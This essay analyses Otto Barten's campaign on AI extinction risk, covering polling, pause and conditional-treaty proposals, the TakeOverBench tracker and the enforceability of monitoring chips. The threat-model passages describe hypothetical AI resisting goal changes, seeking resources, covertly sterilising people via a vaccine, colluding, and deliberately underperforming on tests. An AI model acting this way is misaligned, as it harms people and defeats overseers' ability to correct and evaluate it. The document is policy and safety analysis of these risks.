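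The Observatory has only weak evidence that awareness leads to support for rules. In its surveys, people who were aware often favoured strong measures such as a government-mandated pause, but so did some people who were unaware. In the December 2022 study, support for military involvement in AI development did not rise with awareness. This slightly eases the worry that publicity will set off a race, although governments could race without public encouragement.

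Support for regulation among people unaware of extinction risk is a problem for Barten's theory. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. Only 34% name AI as a cause of extinction. Politicians could apparently win support for at least moderate rules from voters who never think about extinction. When such rules fail, something else must be stopping them, perhaps company lobbying or the low priority voters give the subject.

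Agreeing with a statement in a poll also takes little commitment. In June 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had just published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Jamie E and Moss (2023) polled American adults about it in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* and cautioned that people who agree with such a statement may not support any particular policy.

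*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is closer to Barten's view of politics but further from his choice of message. It argues that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions decide the outcome. In the United States, it argues, this currently favours the technology industry, and only large-scale public mobilisation would change that. But in a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every group, and jobs and children were the strongest. Meindertsma's experience with the Dutch petition was similar.

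The message test is consistent with the conversion rates, because an article can convince someone that AI might end humanity without making that person want to act. However, the test is evidence against the assumption that awareness will lead to mobilisation. Barten has considered changing the message, but is somewhat sceptical that warning of an AI takeover would work much better than warning of extinction.

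A better reason for Barten to keep talking about extinction is that the message affects which rules people ask for. A campaign about jobs might win retraining schemes or a tax on automation, and one about children might win age checks on chatbots. But a company could comply with all of these measures while training a system that nobody can control. Barten needs voters to want a halt to dangerous training, and people who are worried about something else are less likely to ask for one.

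## Barten's case for a pause, a conditional treaty and better threat models

Barten discussed postponing AGI on LessWrong in November 2020, but his first essay in TIME, *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* (February 2023), did not call for the halt to dangerous training that he now wants voters to demand. He and his co-author Yampolskiy asked for much less: more AI safety researchers than the roughly 100 then working, research into international regulation, and companies that kept the public informed.

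Barten and Yampolskiy's case for alarm starts with an AGI that does AI research and so keeps improving itself. They knew of no theoretical limit to this improvement. Nobody knows how to change a system's goal once it has begun improving itself. They expected such a system to resist, because it could not achieve its current goal if somebody replaced that goal. More resources help with almost any goal, so an AI may seek them whatever people built it for, a tendency that researchers call instrumental convergence. Barten and Yampolskiy also imagined an AI with the task of making a universal vaccine against a mutating virus. Fewer people would mean fewer mutations, so the AI might add something to the vaccine that makes people infertile.

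In 2026 otto.barten suggested a weakness in the first step. AI needs algorithms, computing power and data, and an AI that rewrites itself improves only the algorithms, so progress might stop far below superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human). The 2023 essay contains a possible answer, since an AI that acquires resources could also acquire computing power. But building the factories to make new chips takes years, which would give people more time to notice and react.

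### From pausing now to pausing later

In July 2023 Barten and Meindertsma published *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction*, the only one of the four TIME essays to call for an immediate AI pause. Under the pause, governments would forbid training any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Regulators would judge this by the amount of computation used in training, adjusting for more efficient algorithms over time. The United States and Britain could act first, and other countries could join them through a treaty at that autumn's summit.

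The AI companies' alternative was to align AI with human values. Barten and Meindertsma doubted that this would be enough even if it worked, because people disagree about values and a superintelligence might impose the wishes of a few chief executives on everyone. People are also bad at foreseeing side effects, such as the effect of steam engines on the climate.

In the essay, Barten and Meindertsma wrote that nobody can predict Magnus Carlsen's chess moves but everybody can predict that he will win. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the cleverer side can lose if it starts from a worse position, and said they could beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program, if it started without its queen. There is also a long record of Carlsen's games and none of wars against AI. Another reader answered that AI would start with advantages of its own in knowledge. The objection does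 spoil the analogy, but a government deciding on a pause only needs to know that humanity might lose.

By May 2024 Barten was no longer calling for an immediate pause. In *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late*, he wanted governments to make companies stop development when AI reached "near-takeover levels". Until then, he wanted governments to license developers, test models, track AI chips and make companies liable for harm.

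In an October 2024 interview, *Ban Advanced AI Before it Is Too Late*, Barten called loss of control the biggest risk and put it five to twenty years away, citing Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. If they were right, a pause that began in 2023 might have to last two decades. In his fourth essay for TIME, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* (November 2024), Barten acknowledged that many people found a pause politically unpalatable. But a single breakthrough might bring AGI within a few months' training, too fast for governments to start negotiating then, so he proposed that they negotiate now and halt AI development later.

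### How the treaty would work

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, states would agree now to halt potentially unsafe training if AI came too close to escaping human control. Barten based it on "if-then commitments", which Hinton, Bengio and others had recommended in the journal Science. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) then reviewed other proposals and worked out the treaty's provisions in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

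The treaty would first set a threshold for training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. European law singles out models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the treaty proposals in the review set thresholds between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues leave the number to AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced AI. Training could continue past the threshold, but under inspection.

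Public testers would examine the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and safety procedures, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers use. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk of loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse, the signatory states would have to make sure development paused. The rules would ideally cover military projects too. Unlike several rival proposals, this one would not let an international laboratory go on building more powerful models.

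The paper is unclear about what happens when testers can't tell whether a model is acceptable. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that it is. In the next, states pause development if the institutes determine that it is not. A model that nobody can prove safe or dangerous would fail the first standard but pass the second. With current tests, this may be true of most of the models that matter.

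In his November 2024 essay, Barten proposed letting developers build more general AI only if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which he gave as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. Ord's estimate of one in ten over a century is about 0.1% a year, some fifty times higher. Reactor engineers can estimate risk from long records of pump and valve failures, but nobody has such records for loss of control. No developer could demonstrate so low a risk today, so a strict regulator would have to stop every developer whose model the rule covered.

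Barten's main argument for the treaty is that people who think AI will never become so dangerous can still sign it, because they expect its condition never to be met. In *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, he saw no rational reason for a sceptic to refuse. But only the halt is conditional. A company above the threshold would have to open its models to government testers from the start, and a sceptic may reasonably object to that. A sceptic may also expect institutes staffed by worried people to report a danger that doesn't exist.

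### Knowing when AI is too close

One of the podcast's hosts pointed out that developers will dispute any finding that their model is dangerous. Barten replied that developers should not be the judges, because they focus almost entirely on making AI more capable and they own shares. Even academics, he said, want to publish before their rivals do. He thought governments should weigh safety against economic benefit, as they traditionally have.

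That settles who decides, but not how they should decide. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that Britain's own institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) reports that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. When a reader complained about the title of the 2024 proposal, Otto (2024) replied in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* that the proposal was meant to outline a solution and that others would have to fill in much of it, "including the crucial question of when to pause".

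The Observatory and PauseAI began to address that question on 22 January 2026, when they released TakeOverBench. Barten, posting as Otto (2026), presented it in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* as a way to track how far AI has come towards a takeover. The site collects scores from existing benchmarks and runs no tests of its own. It matches the scores to dangerous abilities named in a 2023 paper on extreme risks, and links those abilities to four scenarios. In these, AI takes over with weapons of mass destruction, by manipulating people, by improving itself, or through collusion between AI systems in powerful positions. According to TakeOverBench, self-improvement requires only skill at AI development, while collusion requires long-term planning, political strategy and situational awareness, which includes an AI's ability to recognise when someone is testing it.

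In spring 2026, TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page listed scores of 85% for situational awareness, 61% for AI development, 23% for political strategy and 12% for long-term planning. One reader asked whether 100% would mean a takeover. "Not really," Barten answered, because nobody knows how capable an AI must be to take over. Most of the percentages are the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly.

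TakeOverBench's planning score depends heavily on the choice of scale. METR, a research group, measures how long human experts take on tasks that AI can complete half the time. The site at first counted eight hours as 100%. Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the group's working lower bound for takeover was 40 hours, then softened this to an initial guess at a warning threshold. The site switched to 40 hours within a week. A score of 12% now means 4.8 hours, which would have been 60% on the old scale.

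Three of TakeOverBench's nine scores were 13 months old in spring 2026, and the whole self-improvement scenario rested on one benchmark. The site had no score for deception, which the 2023 paper includes, and a deceptive model might deliberately do badly on the other tests. TakeOverBench is useful for drawing attention to worrying abilities, but no government could use it to decide when to stop a training run.

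A LessWrong reader worried that careless companies would train their models to score well. Barten thought companies had little commercial reason to pursue skills such as making bioweapons, and could use the existing benchmarks anyway.

Barten wants to work out the threat models first. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Solving the Right Problem* describes a systematic review, with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, of how researchers think AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Researchers could then look for the level of each AI ability at which a scenario becomes possible, and after that for tests to measure it. Until this work is done, no one can reliably say that the treaty's condition has been met.

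Researchers who think AI could cause extinction disagree widely about how it would happen. *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment* contrasts takeover by a self-improving AI with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them. Barten's treaty fits the first threat much better, because a government can halt a training run before it produces a dangerous system. Gradual disempowerment might never involve a run that looks dangerous on its own.

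Barten also brings his own views to the review. In February 2024 he published *What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk*, a reply to researcher Paul Christiano's account of how humans might lose control. The project will be more persuasive if people who hold rival views accept its results.

### Finding the hidden chips

Even a clear danger signal would achieve little if countries could cheat. The podcast's hosts pointed out that nuclear weapons have spread despite treaties, and that AI is easier to build and gets cheaper every year. Barten called nuclear treaties a relative success because there has been no nuclear war. One host reasonably replied that this was luck, and listed at least six near misses.

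Barten's better answer was that governments could control chip manufacturing without watching every programmer. Advanced chips depend on a long supply chain with very few companies at some stages, including a single German supplier of the giant mirrors used to make them. This partly answers the objection in *AI pause will likely backfire* that enforcing a global pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Barten, too, is sceptical of universal surveillance. But controlling factories is enough only while training dangerous AI requires a great many chips.

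In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the policies in eight proposals by whether they stop misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, bring new chips under monitoring, or find existing hidden chips. They then asked whether each kind of policy would still work if a dangerous training run needed fewer chips. Policies against misuse of monitored chips would still work fairly well, since inspectors can cut the power to a whole site as a last resort. Tracking new chips would too, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, but finding hidden chips would become much harder.

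Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite detection starts to fail below roughly 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent in other chips. Satellites can spot a site that size because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for such a small building. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure is based on one open-source analysis, whose image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the four below.

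*Is a pause enforceable?*, the LessWrong summary, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as training runs need more than about 10,000 of these chips. That threshold applies only if nobody is hiding chips, which a government breaking a treaty certainly would. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that about a million chips worldwide may be impossible to trace to an owner, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest secret cluster. For a determined cheat, the threshold is therefore probably well above 10,000 chips.

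Some proposed limits are already too low to enforce against hidden sites. One of the eight proposals would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At typical efficiency, 1,000 H100s could do that much computation in about a month, and satellites would probably miss them.

This problem grows over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A dangerous training run that needed a million H100s today would need only 10,000 after about four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that chips keep accumulating even during a pause that everyone obeys, so a secret project could catch up with the paused frontier sooner. A pause might therefore need limits on research and chip production as well as on training. Koopmanschap and Barten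 leave research bans to future work.

Their analysis also gives a reason to start tracking chips early. If inspectors track every new chip, they only have to search for hidden ones once, when the agreement begins, but every year without tracking adds to the number they may have to find. So even a treaty that postpones the halt until AI becomes dangerous should start tracking chips right away.

### Who would sign

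The paper on enforcement leaves open how the United States and China would check on each other. Barten has argued since 2024 that the treaty needs both countries. In May 2025, after the two countries agreed to lower tariffs, Barten made the case in the South China Morning Post's *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*. Barten argued that each country may refuse to regulate alone for fear of falling behind, and that a treaty solves this by binding both. China would also benefit because limits on computing power would apply equally to both countries, unlike US export controls.

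Barten's November 2024 essay listed China among the countries with an AI safety institute, but Scholefield and colleagues found that it had no official national institute, only five organisations that together did similar work. They also expect that an institute may be able to run its most intrusive tests only on domestic models. American officials would then have to trust a Chinese finding that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa. Joint inspections might help, but neither government is likely to let the other examine its most valuable models.

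Barten admitted on the podcast that relations between the two countries were bad for cooperation. He hoped that opinion would shift as AI became visibly more capable, and he thought the European Union's code for AI companies was already close to parts of the proposal. He said the treaty had great support among people who work on existential risk, except those who want an immediate pause. He did not name any government that had adopted it.

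In 2026 a LessWrong commenter claimed that there was much less appetite for conditional rules than for direct ones. Barten asked where the appetite for direct ones was. The Observatory had campaigned for a conditional treaty and would "happily sign up" for an unconditional pause, but he saw no appetite for either. If he is right, making the halt conditional has not yet won the political support that was supposed to justify the condition.

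The remark seems to differ from what Barten told the podcast in May 2025. In the machine transcript, which spells "pause" as "POS", he says he finds it hard to support a pause right now, then says he does support it, along with PauseAI's work. He goes on, "I'm personally campaigning for a pause right now", but the transcript runs this into the next sentence and is missing either a full stop or the word "not", so his meaning is unclear. He then says that if he were king of the Netherlands, with the power to pause AI, he would still hesitate, because AI was probably not at a dangerous level yet and there were big economic reasons to continue.

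Both statements can be sincere. In 2025 Barten was describing what a ruler should do, and in 2026 what a campaign group would accept when it had neither kind of agreement. AI had also improved in the meantime, and "not at that level yet" stops being a reason once AI is capable enough. Still, the two statements suggest that Barten sees the conditional treaty as a compromise he can defend rather than the only acceptable policy.

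Barten thinks the United Nations should control AGI if somebody builds it. In another 2026 comment he called for "a Baruch plan for AGI", after the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. His reason is probably a worry he raised in a separate discussion of what would happen if an American agency's AI gave it overwhelming power. He expected the agency to hand control to the American government, but worried that the more than 95% of the world's people who are not American would have no say in what followed.

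The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and the rivalry between the United States and China could also prevent a new one. In 2023, Barten and Meindertsma doubted that any organisation could control a superintelligence, and that doubt would apply to the UN too. The treaty also raises a problem of fair representation. The South China Morning Post article assumes that the rest of the world will follow once China and the United States lead, but nearly four-fifths of humanity lives in neither country.
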